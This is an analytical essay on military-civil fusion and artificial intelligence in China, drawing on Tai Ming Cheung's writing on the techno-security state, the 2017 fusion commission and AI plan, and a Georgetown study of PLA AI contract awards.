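# Military-civil fusion and artificial intelligence in Tai Ming Cheung's account of the Chinese techno-security state

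## Cheung's techno-security state and the place of military-civil fusion in it

Military-civil fusion (MCF) is China's policy of joining the civilian and defence parts of its economy into one system that serves both. It is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because China's best-known AI developers include commercial companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. Analysts disagree about how far MCF draws such companies into work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

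Tai Ming Cheung, a political scientist at UC San Diego who has spent much of his career studying the Chinese defence industry, has written one of the most detailed academic accounts of military-civil fusion (MCF). In his book *Innovate to Dominate* (2022), he argues that Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, is building a "techno-security state", and that MCF is one of its main components. The US Department of Defense funded the decade of research behind the book, according to a review by Bitzinger (2023), also titled *Innovate to Dominate*.

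### What a techno-security state is

In *Inside China’s Techno-Security State*, Cheung (2022) defines a techno-security state as an innovation-centred, security-maximising regime that prioritises technological, defence and national security capabilities. A heightened sense of threat and powerful domestic pro-security coalitions push a government in that direction. Cheung applies the term to the United States as well as to China, and much of his argument compares the two.

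Cheung gives the Chinese techno-security state four components in *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State and its Strategic Implications*, a paper for a Japanese defence institute that draws on the book. They are a national security state that watches for threats at home as much as abroad, a development strategy built on innovation, the strengthening of the PLA, and MCF. The September 2022 brief adds a fifth, economic securitization, which means insulating the economy from foreign disruption. Cheung dates this addition to the late 2010s and treats the American sanctions of May 2018 on ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, as the wake-up call. He listed four components again in a 2025 lecture, reported in Baylor University's *Dr. Cheung discusses China’s techno-security state in the Department’s guest lecture*, but MCF appears in every version.

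### How fusion became a national strategy

Military-civil fusion addresses a long-standing gap between China's civilian economy and its defence industry. *Back to the Future* (Cheung, 2025) recounts that from 1949 to the early 1980s China stood on a permanent war footing and devoted much of its industry to military production. The reforms of the 1980s then shrank the armed forces and the defence industry and moved resources to the civilian economy, which grew rich and opened to the world. The defence industry remained overwhelmingly state-owned, and by the 1990s it could produce only outdated weapons derived from foreign ones.

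By then the military and civilian sides were separate. According to *China is the U.S.’s techno-security bogeyman*, The China Project's review of Cheung's book, people in China typically spend their whole careers inside one bureaucratic system, or *xitong*, and the state has done little to train professionals who could work on both sides.

On Bitzinger's reading of the book, MCF aims to close that gap in two ways. The first is to transfer commercial technology, above all in information and communications, to the arms industry. The second, more ambitious way is to build a common base of research and production that civilian and military users both draw on, without the need for transfer. For example, an AI company that adapts an image-recognition product for an army buyer would be transferring technology, while a national laboratory that develops the underlying method for both kinds of user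 would belong to the common base.

Military-civil fusion (MCF) built on earlier governments' policies for "civil-military integration", as The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* (2019) explains. In Cheung's account, it was a mid-level priority before Xi and competed with many others for attention. Xi raised it to a national strategy in 2015, reasoning that security now mattered at least as much as economic growth. He became chair of a new party commission for it in January 2017, and in March 2018 the leadership approved a formal strategy outline, which it has never published. The party also wrote MCF into its constitution.

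Cheung calls MCF the "crucial link" between national security, economic development and technological innovation. In the Japanese paper, he says Xi came to this view through his early years in office, when he worked on military modernisation, national security and science policy and learned that each depended on a channel between civilian and military institutions that hardly existed. Cheung infers this from Xi's growing involvement, with the chairmanship as his main evidence. The argument for MCF holds even without this account of Xi, because a national push for innovation does little for the army if the most inventive engineers work in civilian firms and laboratories and the army cannot reach them.

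MCF also works alongside two other processes in the book. In the first, selective authoritarian mobilization and innovation (SAMI), the leadership picks a few projects and concentrates the country's resources on them by command from the top. Its model is the Maoist programme that produced China's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. The second, "introduce, digest, assimilate and re-innovate" (IDAR), means acquiring foreign technology and improving on it. Bitzinger takes Cheung to imply that MCF gives the other two their force.

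### Five factors for comparing states

In *China and the U.S. Compete for Global Techno-Security Dominance*, Cheung (2022) compares techno-security states on five factors taken from earlier studies of technology and the state. The table gives his 2022 reading of each country.

| Factor | What it asks | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Who leads: central bodies, actors lower down, or both? | Centralised and top-down | Market-driven and bottom-up |
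| Governance regime | Does the state win firms' participation with rewards or with penalties? | Mostly "controlled", with tentative moves towards "steered" | "Governed" |
| Hybridization | How far do public and private institutions mix, and civilian and military ones? | Little effect so far | Extensive, but under strain |
| Threat perception | How dangerous does the leadership think the world is? | Dire, with the United States as main adversary | A minor influence on China policy until the late 2010s |
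| Techno-nationalism | Does the state close off its technology or share it? | Dependence on foreign technology, with a drive for self-reliance | Primacy, with growing interest in allies' technology |

Hybridization is the factor that most directly affects civilian AI firms, and it has two easily confused forms. It can mix public and private, as when a private company joins a state-led civilian project, or civilian and military, as when a state-owned civilian institute works for the army. Only a private civilian firm with a defence customer combines both forms.

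The governance regime matters nearly as much, and Cheung distinguishes three kinds. Under *controlled interdependence*, China's principal model from the start, party and state agencies plan centrally, issue orders and punish those who do not comply. This works because the state owns most of the organisations concerned. Under *steered interdependence*, the state sets broad directions, funds them and gives markets a larger role. Cheung takes the idea partly from the economist Barry Naughton, who calls China's use of such plans "grand steerage". Under *governed interdependence*, the American arrangement, the state offers incentives such as cost-sharing, and private firms take on security work because it is profitable and the government absorbs part of the risk.

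Cheung does not work out what each regime would mean for a private AI company, but we can infer this fairly directly. Under control, most defence AI work should go to state-owned organisations. A private company would take part when it had something they lacked, and it would have little freedom to refuse. Under steering, it would pursue funding in fields named in a plan, such as the State Council's 2017 plan for AI, and some of its products would reach the military. Under governance, it would weigh a military contract like any other, and many companies would decline.

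Cheung is unsure which regime private technology firms now face. In 2022 he saw tentative moves towards steering, but cited the 2021 regulatory crackdown on Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as a reason to doubt that those moves would last. The crackdown showed that the state could punish its largest private technology companies, but it is much weaker evidence about defence work, since a government may discipline a company for many reasons without asking it to build anything for the army.

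### The 2022 verdict and its readers

Cheung wrote in July 2022 that hybridization "has yet to make a significant impact" on the Chinese techno-security state, although China had been laying the foundations for a robust and expansive military-civil fusion framework since the second half of the 2010s. China aimed to match the American level of fusion within about a decade. Cheung considered the structural barriers high, but he thought Xi's active leadership meant that "the prospects for success are positive".

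Cheung assesses both the current state of MCF and its prospects, but reviewers have mostly focused on the current state. The reviewer for The China Project writes that much of the book deals with MCF "or a lack thereof", and quotes Cheung comparing American export controls to "wielding a sledgehammer to fix an errant nail". Bitzinger finds in the book structural, normative, institutional and operational obstacles to fusion. He also worries that Xi's tight personal control could discourage the risk-taking that fields such as AI need. Some of Bitzinger's evidence is dated, because he cites a speech in which Xi complained that MCF lacked policies, concepts and top-level coordination, which Xi gave in 2015, before the commission or the strategy outline existed.

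The reviews also leave some doubt about the size of the Chinese effort. The China Project reports that the techno-security state costs China 3.5 per cent of its economic output, against about 6 per cent for the United States. Cheung, citing the same book in 2025, puts the Chinese share at 5 to 6 per cent and the American share at 6 to 7. The difference may arise because he counts a wide range of organisations with only secondary ties to security. On his figures, China is not far behind the United States in the share of resources it commits, and its weakness lies in integrating the parts of the system.

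Other specialists agreed with Cheung about the present state of MCF. In a 2021 ChinaFile discussion in which Cheung also took part, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai wrote that only a limited proportion of China's high-tech enterprises actively or openly supported the military, though they expected the number to grow. They were arguing against a view then common in Washington. CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) recounts that Vice President Mike Pence, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and other officials had raised MCF in speeches and used it to justify a broad range of policies.

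Cheung's optimism about the future of military-civil fusion (MCF) is harder to defend. It rests almost entirely on Xi's will, and Xi had been pushing MCF since 2015 without, by Cheung's own judgement, much result. The best reply is that the strategy was young. The leadership had approved the outline only in 2018, and Cheung said in the ChinaFile discussion that it was still too early to say definitively what MCF was.

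### The term disappears

In its early years, the government promoted MCF loudly through policy documents, trade fairs and open research. According to Cheung's *National Strategic Integration* (2023), the authorities censored the term in 2019 as foreign criticism grew, and it largely vanished from public view.

Cheung argues that national strategic integration (NSI) has replaced military-civil fusion (MCF). NSI is his short name for the "integrated national strategic system" that Xi spoke of in 2017. Xi returned to the idea in March 2023 before military delegates to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. His priorities ranged from joint innovation and national laboratories to strategic reserves and support for the PLA's goals for 2027, its centenary. Cheung describes NSI as a "bigger, bolder, and broader undertaking" than MCF. It would coordinate the most strategic parts of the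 economy, the technology system and the security apparatus, across central and provincial government and across the state and private sectors. He expects it to cover emerging technologies, including AI.

NSI looks like MCF with a wider remit and a less notorious name. In his 2022 writings, Cheung treated the integrated system as the goal and MCF as the means of reaching it. A year later he treated MCF as the predecessor, although his own diagram of NSI still includes the MCF strategy, and the commission that Xi set up for MCF is still the main body in charge. The 2023 brief describes MCF as "shelved" in its opening summary but as a continuing priority under a censored name in its closing pages. The second description fits the rest of his evidence better.

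### Does silence mean secrecy?

Beijing has published no major policy document on NSI. Cheung suggests that either the idea has failed to gain traction or the authorities do not want foreigners to notice it. He thinks the evidence "leans heavily" towards the second explanation.

The motive is believable, given what happened to MCF. But a government hurt by foreign criticism would keep quiet about a programme whether it was stalled or thriving. Withholding documents is also not unusual, since the leadership did not publish the 2018 MCF strategy even while officials were still promoting the policy.

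Cheung also counted articles containing the full Chinese name of NSI in four major state media outlets and on the defence ministry's website. The count averaged under 20 a year from 2017 to 2021 and reached 127 in the first nine months of 2023. These figures do not directly measure how often the term "military-civil fusion" appeared. A leadership trying to hide the concept of NSI would be unlikely to let state media name it so often. Cheung attributes the increase to Xi's speeches, which is surely right. Beijing probably now tolerates the name but keeps the details secret.

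Better evidence comes from institutions and plans. In March 2023 the leadership created a Central Science and Technology Commission. Cheung (2025) reports in *China’s Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* that its official duties include coordinating "military-civil S&T fusion development". Four years after the censorship, a party document was using a close variant of the banned phrase to describe the work of a high-ranking new body. China's fifteenth Five-Year Plan, issued in March 2026, devotes a chapter to the integrated strategies and capabilities that Cheung calls NSI. Analysts read it as the chapter on MCF, and Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* identifies content that no earlier plan under Xi had contained, including the submission of military requirements. *The Staged Death of China’s Military-Civil Fusion*,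 a 2026 article, concludes, as Cheung does, that Beijing stopped talking about the strategy but kept pursuing it.

That is enough to reject the idea that China gave the policy up. It does not show that fusion is working, because a plan is evidence only of what a government wants. Secrecy and slow progress can also coexist, and Cheung's comments in May 2025 suggest that they do. He called NSI "opaque and still in its infancy" and described it as a black box, eight years after Xi first used the phrase. Only evidence of outcomes, such as records of who sells what to the PLA, can show whether fusion is succeeding in secret or falling short.

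### Where private firms enter the newer model

Cheung's most concrete recent account of private companies is in his November 2025 report, which also revises SAMI. The S, which stood for "selective" in the 2022 book, now stands for "strong". Cheung explains that Mao's China was poor and had to choose a handful of projects, while Xi's China can afford to pursue many and wants to turn size into power. Bitzinger had already noticed in the book that under Xi "everything is a priority". But Cheung wrote in 2022 that top-down coordination could manage only a select number of high-priority projects. That limit makes it poorly suited to fusion across thousands of private firms.

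The state now assembles teams of organisations, called innovation consortia, to work on particular technical problems. China has about two dozen at the central level. Central state-owned enterprises lead them, and their core members include universities, research institutes, local state firms and private companies. For most of these consortia, state agencies arrange the membership and choose the leader. In the provinces, local actors have formed thousands of looser consortia, mainly for commercial reasons.

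These bodies belong to what Beijing calls the "new whole-of-nation system", which Cheung had described in 2022 as a promising example of steering that could bring in market finance and reduce state intervention. The central consortia look closer to control, because even though a private company can be a core member, a state enterprise runs the project and officials have decided its purpose.

These consortia are also only indirect evidence of military-civil fusion, because a private firm that joins one is working with the state but not necessarily for the military. The fields Cheung lists include industrial software, computing power networks, new energy, advanced materials and carbon capture. Several have obvious military uses, and computing power networks are important for AI, but Cheung names no private AI company among the members.

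## The two decisions of 2017: a commission for fusion and a national plan for AI

In January 2017 the party created a commission to run MCF, and in July the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. The two decisions came from different parts of the system, and little connected them at the time beyond shared vocabulary.

### A commission above the ministries

The Politburo, a body of about 25 senior party leaders, decided on 22 January to set up what official English reports call the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development. According to Xinhua's *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development* (2017), it would be the central agency for "decision-making, deliberation and coordination" on major questions in the field. It would report to the Politburo and its Standing Committee, an inner circle that then had seven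 members.

Xi chaired the commission. Lafferty's *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms* names three other Standing Committee members as Xi's deputies: Premier Li Keqiang, Liu Yunshan and Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli. Four of the Standing Committee's seven members therefore sat on the commission, so it largely reported to its own leaders. Zhang also ran the commission's office, a job that normally goes to someone more junior. *Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development*, a note from the Indian research centre CCAS, also lists the security chief Meng Jianzhu and both vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA.

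The commission held its first plenary session on 20 June. Zhao's *Call to merge civil and military work* (2017) reports that members adopted rules for the commission and its office, a work plan, and guidelines for setting up local departments. Xi promised private companies more room in a defence sector that state-owned contractors still dominated. China Daily's *Deeper Civil-Military Integration* (2017) reproduces the main points of his speech, in which he asked for state guidance combined with market forces and for lower barriers to entry. He named oceans, outer space, cyberspace, biology and new energy as fields that could serve both military and civilian purposes. He did not name AI, although the State Council issued its AI plan only a month later.

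At a session in March 2018, the commission adopted the strategy outline, which Beijing has never published. Xinhua's *Xi stresses military-civilian integration in new era* (2018) calls it a "guideline" and gives none of its text. The same session approved a list of demonstration zones and called for breakthroughs in equipment procurement, the pricing of military products and taxation. Outsiders therefore know the strategy's main topics but cannot tell whether it imposes any duty on private firms.

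### What the commission can and cannot do

Before 2017 nobody was in charge of fusion as a whole. Lafferty describes how departments under the State Council and the Central Military Commission each managed part of the policy, such as the defence industries or defence research, and none could instruct the others. The highest office dedicated to fusion was a department in the industry ministry with no discernible power to set or enforce policy. A 2010 guideline spread management across at least 20 institutions. In 2012 the government tried a coordinating group of 23 departments, but its members held equal rank and could not settle disputes among themselves. Meanwhile, military and civilian institutes were receiving separate grants to study the same technologies.

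A commission under Xi outranks both ministries and military departments, so it can decide for them when they disagree about who sets a standard or who pays for a shared laboratory.

The fusion commission has no mandate to buy equipment or license firms. The Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department runs the PLA's procurement website, where more than 1,000 projects a year went out to competitive bid in 2016 and 2017, according to Lafferty's figures. The defence industry regulator and agencies under the Central Military Commission handle permits and had begun to simplify them, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *In Drive for Tech Independence, Xi Doubles Down on Civil-Military Fusion*. An AI company with a product for the army would deal with those offices and probably never with the fusion commission.

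In practice, the commission relies on other bodies to carry out its decisions. At its October 2018 meeting, it called for fewer approvals, lower entry thresholds, competitive procurement, and better procedures for payments, tax refunds and qualifications (Xinhua 2018). Lafferty thinks the new structure is an improvement but doubts that the commission's rank alone will solve the problem, because the leadership expects companies and local officials to comply and does not acknowledge that doing so may go against their interests.

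Analysts disagree about the results of MCF. Tobin, Goldman and Kurata (2024), in *Beyond Fusion*, judge it a success by the measures that matter most to the United States, citing the BeiDou satellite navigation system, shipbuilding and the Tianhe supercomputers. But BeiDou began as a military system and a military university led the development of Tianhe, so these examples offer little evidence about whether the PLA can draw on private AI firms. A later article in War on the Rocks finds a persistent divide between military and civilian actors after a decade of effort. Kania (2023), in testimony to a US congressional commission, called progress uneven, with more headway in emerging industries than in traditional defence sectors. If she is right, AI should be one of the fields where fusion has advanced furthest.

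### The commission today

The commission still exists, though the slogan "military-civil fusion" has fallen out of use. Cheung bases his account of its present role on He Kun, a specialist at the PLA's National Defense University, who wrote in May 2023 that it was responsible for designing, coordinating and supervising NSI. Cheung concludes that the commission and the Central Science and Technology Commission, created in March 2023, are "most likely" the main agencies leading NSI. He describes them as working alongside each other but does not say how authority is divided between them. Judging by their remits, the newer body probably leads on research, while the older one also handles matters such as logistics, infrastructure and mobilisation, but this is a guess.

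The public record after 2023 mostly covers policy and contains little about the commission itself. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) notes that the party leadership resolved in July 2024 to spur fusion by reforming defence science and industry, without giving details or a timetable. At least one deputy has presumably changed, since Han Zheng, a deputy in 2018, left the Standing Committee in 2022. Beijing has not made clear whether the commission's powers or membership have changed since 2025.

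### The AI plan and its targets

The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The table lists the plan's goals for three dates, taken from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The "core" industry is AI itself, and "related" industries are those whose growth AI is supposed to drive. One trillion renminbi (RMB) was worth about 150 billion US dollars at the time.

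| Year | Position China should reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over RMB 150 billion | Over RMB 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over RMB 400 billion | Over RMB 5 trillion |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over RMB 1 trillion | Over RMB 10 trillion |

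The plan gives no separate figure for defence. Its 2025 goals list defence last among the fields where AI should be in wide use, after manufacturing, medicine, cities and agriculture, and its 2030 goals include defence in a similar list.

### The military-civil passage

Military-civil integration is one of the plan's six main tasks and takes up a single paragraph. The State Council wants regular channels of communication among research institutes, universities, enterprises and "military industry units". It also wants AI technology to move in both directions between the military and civilian sides, and it wants common technical standards and shared research platforms. The plan names military uses for AI in command and decision-making, defence equipment, and war-gaming, which the translators render as "military deduction".

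The most important provision for companies is that the State Council would "encourage" civilian researchers to take part in major defence projects in AI. It also wants all kinds of AI technology to become "quickly embedded" in defence innovation. The paragraph does not name any firms, set a quota or deadline, or specify consequences for companies that do not take part.

It has no budget either. The plan's general funding provisions offer AI developers support including public research funds, tax relief for small firms and start-ups, and venture capital that the state would help to attract. A company can benefit from all of these without doing any defence work. Money for dual-use business came through other channels. *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (The Wire China, 2024) describes a major state-run fund that invests in firms with dual-use products, and finds that listed companies had begun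 obscuring the fund's name.

The plan's duties fall on government agencies, which must divide up the tasks, draw up schedules and submit to annual assessments. When the State Council calls for tougher discipline of the AI industry, it is referring to data abuse, privacy violations and unethical conduct.

The State Council gave overall coordination of the AI plan to a leading group for science and technology reform and put the implementation office in the Ministry of Science and Technology. The plan's chapter on implementation names no military body and does not mention the fusion commission, which Xi had been chairing for six months. The gap between the two has narrowed since the party reorganisation of 2023, which abolished the leading group. The Central Science and Technology Commission now has formal responsibility for both national science policy and fusion in science and technology.

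### The "national team"

In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology chose four companies to build national "open innovation platforms" for AI. It assigned autonomous driving to Baidu, city management to Alibaba's cloud business, medical imaging to Tencent, and voice to iFlytek, a speech-technology company. Chinese media called them the AI "national team". The ministry added SenseTime, for computer vision, in 2018 and ten more companies in 2019.

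A platform company opens some of its software, data and computing services to smaller developers, who build products on top of them. This is more ordinary than the conscription the name suggests. It fits a line in the plan about helping leading firms set up open-source platforms so that small and medium-sized AI companies can grow. The companies already had strong businesses in the fields they were given, so the ministry was largely recognising what existed. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) make the same point about the plan as a whole in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, noting that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets.

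None of the four assignments is a defence task. However, in a passage on AI innovation platforms in general, the State Council calls for "military-civilian sharing and joint use" of all kinds of platforms, under the rules on military-civil integration. Read broadly, this covers the national team. A defence institute might then use iFlytek's speech tools as any other developer would, and the company could support military work without a military contract. The clause makes such use legitimate but is not evidence that it happened. Membership of the national team is therefore poor evidence that a company works for the PLA, though it is good evidence of closeness to the state.

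### Order, payment or invitation

Cheung has said little about AI. In his 2023 brief, it appears in two lists that he takes from China's five-year plan for 2021–2025. The first names it as an emerging technology alongside quantum information, neuroscience, and deep-sea and deep-space technology. The second gives six fields for new national laboratories, including biotechnology and modern energy systems. He connects both lists to Xi's priorities for NSI. The emphasis on national laboratories puts state institutions at the centre and leaves open what companies like Baidu would contribute. The analysis below applies his framework to the AI plan but is not his own.

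The plan looks like steering in Cheung's terms, since it leaves technical choices to companies and makes "market-dominant" development one of its basic principles. Its paragraph on military-civil fusion has even less force for civilian firms, since it invites them to join defence projects but adds no reward of its own. The commission instead issues instructions from the top, as in Cheung's controlled model, but to ministries, provinces and military departments. Together, the two decisions put pressure on officials to open defence projects to private AI firms but gave those firms no legal duty to join.

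The Chinese state can impose explicit duties on companies when it wants to. As Tobin and colleagues point out, Chinese laws direct commercial shipping companies to support the military. The AI plan contains no comparable instruction, although the unpublished outline of 2018 might. A company that depends on regulators for licences and on ministries for data may still feel that it cannot refuse the state's invitation. But if such informal pressure were enough to bring firms in, Xi would have had less reason to spend his first speech to the commission on barriers to entry.

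### A plan for growth, carried out by cities

On a rival reading, the AI plan was chiefly an economic programme, and local governments carried out much of it. The plan's structure supports this reading. All the numerical targets in the table are industry sizes, and the State Council's text gives far more space to factories, hospitals, courts and care for the elderly than to the armed forces. The follow-up also came from a civilian body, the industry ministry, which in December 2017 issued a three-year action plan with concrete metrics, reproduced in DigiChina's *Translation*.

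In *China's Military-Civil Fusion (MCF) Strategy*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Chu (2022) finds that competition among cities to attract high-tech companies and entrepreneurs drove China's AI strategy as much as geostrategic concerns did. For a mayor who wants investment and jobs, a start-up that sells software to hospitals is as useful as one that sells to the army.

But Chu gives the two forces equal weight, so the thesis does not support a purely economic reading. The plan's opening does not support one either, because the State Council describes AI there as a new focus of international competition and a matter of national security. Lafferty cites the plan as a clear example of the leadership's wish to use corporate and civilian advances for defence.

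Local control did not keep the military out, either. CSET's *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology* translates a programme for 2018–2020 that the city drafted partly to meet the requirements of the national AI plan, expanding one paragraph of the State Council's text into a whole municipal programme. Tobin and colleagues cite an estimate that almost every provincial and municipal government formed its own fusion committee. The national plan's main purpose was economic, but the local governments competing for AI companies also had fusion committees and fusion plans. They had good reason to present ordinary industrial projects as contributions to national defence, so their announcements are an unreliable measure of how much defence work firms were doing.

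### AI and fusion in the plan for 2026–2030

The Wire China counted at least ten mentions of military-civil fusion in the five-year plan of 2016. The plan for 2026–2030 has a chapter on NSI, which is another name for much the same goal.

AI has become far more prominent, mostly as an economic matter. People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) reports that the plan calls for full implementation of "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI through the economy and society. At a press conference in November 2026, planning officials presented the initiative as a way to foster new drivers of growth, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). The 2017 plan also treated AI mainly as an economic matter.

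The military side has changed more. Jamestown Foundation finds a new emphasis on "spin-on" mechanisms, which bring civilian technology into the PLA. In 2017 the State Council had spoken of technology moving in both directions, and Xi had complained about barriers but said little about how to overcome them. Jamestown also reads the repetition of old policies as a sign that earlier reforms had limited effect, which is fair, since governments seldom repeat orders that have already been carried out. Its analysts differ in emphasis. Jamestown Foundation's *A Five-Year Plan for Managed Confrontation*, on the proposals that the party approved in October 2025, treats the new plan as the culmination of ten years' work under Xi to fuse economic planning, security strategy and technological control.

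Beijing has accompanied the 2026 plan with regulations and implementation mechanisms intended to make compliance more binding. Their effect on AI firms depends on whom they bind. If they apply only to ministries and PLA departments, private developers are in roughly the same position as in 2017, though more strongly encouraged to take part and perhaps able to win contracts more easily. If they extend to private suppliers, China will have moved from steering these firms towards controlling them.

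## Which organisations win the Chinese military's AI contracts

A private company that wants to develop or make weapons and equipment for the PLA may need up to three approvals: a licence for weapons research and production, a qualification as an equipment manufacturer, and a secrecy qualification. Under an official policy on private capital, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), officials are to link these separate systems. The number of approvals needed depends on how sensitive the contract is, according to CSET's *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises*.

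The company can then look for work on the PLA's procurement website, where military units post requests for proposals. If it bids and wins, the PLA publishes an award notice with the company's name and usually the price. The PLA awards some contracts directly to a single supplier without competition.

### What kept private firms out

Historically, only state-owned defence companies could compete for most major weapons contracts. In April 2017 the PLA opened projects worth about 6 billion yuan (US$870 million) to private companies, but it still relied on a handful of large state-owned companies for most of its needs, Laura Zhou reported in the South China Morning Post.

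The government has promised to change this. The policy in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on Encouraging and Channeling Private Capital* offers private investors the same treatment as state-owned defence enterprises in market entry, tax and competition for work. Grevatt's *China launches ‘deregulation trial' for private sector defence contractors* describes further reforms that Beijing introduced during the 2021–2025 five-year plan to encourage private companies to enter military research and production.

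In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found that many were open only to companies that had operated for at least three years. DeepSeek, an AI developer founded in 2023, could not have met that condition until 2026.

Companies still have good reasons to bid. A public contract can lead to invitation-only work, which often has higher profit margins than civilian work, and registered military suppliers can receive subsidies.

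### The Georgetown study

The best public evidence on who wins these contracts comes from McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study that Tai Ming Cheung helped review. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They matched project titles against a keyword list and separately asked a language model to judge whether each notice was AI-related. A person resolved any disagreements between the two methods.

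They define "AI-related" broadly to include any system that may use AI, hardware that may enable it, and the collection or processing of data, but they exclude medical projects. Drones, virtual-reality trainers and servers can all qualify. Many of these contracts are therefore for equipment that may use or support AI and have little to do with building models.

The notices name 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, then examined the 338 organisations with two or more awards. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions, and nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that report no state ownership.

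The other 1,222 winners, 78 per cent of the total, had a single award each and remain unclassified. The study's best-known finding, that nearly three-quarters of suppliers are nontraditional vendors, therefore applies only to the 338 repeat winners. Among all 1,560 winners, the share could be anywhere from 16 per cent, if none of the single-award winners were nontraditional vendors, to 94 per cent, if all of them were. It is probably towards the upper end, because nontraditional vendors make up three-quarters of the repeat winners with fewer than ten contracts, and single-award winners probably resemble those more than they resemble the biggest winners.

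Sun's (2026) article in The Diplomat, *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, describes the 338 as the entities that won AI-related contracts, but that number excludes most of the winners.

### Suppliers, contracts and money

The table shows the 338 repeat winners' share of the work, measured in three ways. The number of state-owned enterprises is the total minus the other two groups. The state-owned enterprises' contract count is estimated from the total value of their contracts, the average value per contract and the share of their notices that give no price.

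| Category | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 (72%) | 764 (48%) | $100.8 million (26%) | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 (12%) | About 410 (26%) | $242.9 million (63%) | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 (16%) | 423 (26%) | $43.4 million (11%) | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors made up most of the suppliers, but they won just under half the contracts and earned about a quarter of the money. On average, each earned about $415,000 over the two years, compared with about $6 million for each state-owned enterprise. Research institutes belonging to state-owned enterprises won only 121 contracts, but these were worth $132.9 million, more than the nontraditional vendors' 764 contracts combined.

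The number of suppliers depends on whether subsidiaries are counted separately. McFaul and colleagues treat China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics, as one organisation, although it has dozens of semi-autonomous research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. This is sensible if the question is who controls the work, but it makes the state sector look like a few large suppliers among many small ones. Merging subsidiaries reduced the number of repeat winners from 439 to 338.

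Sun concludes from the same study and from later work on DeepSeek that private firms "are doing most of the delivering". The CSET figures support the narrower claim that the PLA now buys AI-related products from many companies outside the state sector, mostly in small amounts. They do not support Sun's conclusion if delivery is measured by the value of the work.

Traditional suppliers are even more prominent among the fifteen organisations with the most contracts, eleven of which are state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts and CETC won 90. The "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that work closely with the PLA, won 114 between them.

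McFaul and colleagues also found that nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, about the same as research institutions (61 per cent) and state-owned enterprises (63 per cent). They take this as a challenge to the idea that state firms face little competition, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that the notices list no more than three bidders, so many losing bids are missing. The comparison also covers only organisations that had already won at least twice. It therefore leaves out small companies that bid repeatedly and always lost, which would hide any higher failure rate among private firms.

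### Specialists, universities and missing giants

Most nontraditional vendors are small and young. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, including 73 between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was making MCF a national strategy. About 208 of the 243 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum shareholders have committed to invest. McFaul and colleagues do not claim that MCF caused the wave of new firms, which would be hard to show because China's civilian technology sector was also growing fast in those years.

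The better-known vendors are specialists. PIESAT processes satellite data and sold the PLA a $572,622 system for big-data analysis and AI. Chengdu JOUAV won 12 contracts, mostly for drones and related technology. Beijing Magicode sells combat simulations for training and war-gaming.

Some of these companies have roots in the state defence industry. The study presents one of them, Sichuan Tengden, as a model of what Beijing wants from MCF. Tengden supplied the PLA Rocket Force with a combat drone, one of the first known cases of a complete weapon system from outside the state-owned industry. Its founder had been a deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments invested in it. The sale is evidence that the PLA will buy a weapon from a new kind of company, but Tengden is a poor example of civilian technology reaching the military because its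 expertise came from the defence industry.

Among universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 contracts and Tsinghua seven, though both already had agreements with defence companies. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of defence links rates as low risk, won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, the tracker rated 14 as medium or low risk and did not include another eight.

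The large consumer AI companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are not among the suppliers that McFaul and colleagues profile, and only five of the 338 organisations have their headquarters in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek. The supplier closest to a large consumer AI company is iFlytek Digital, the only nontraditional vendor with as many as 20 contracts, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a member of the AI "national team", until 2021, when iFlytek sold its shares to buyers who included iFlytek executives.

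That absence is only moderate evidence that the giants stay away, because the study names only a few dozen of the 1,560 winners, and a large company could sell through a reseller or an affiliate whose ownership is hard to trace. On the public record, though, the typical private supplier is a small specialist, quite unlike the companies that the Pentagon added to its Section 1260H list in June 2026. Trivium China reported that those additions include Alibaba and Baidu.

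### What the public notices leave out

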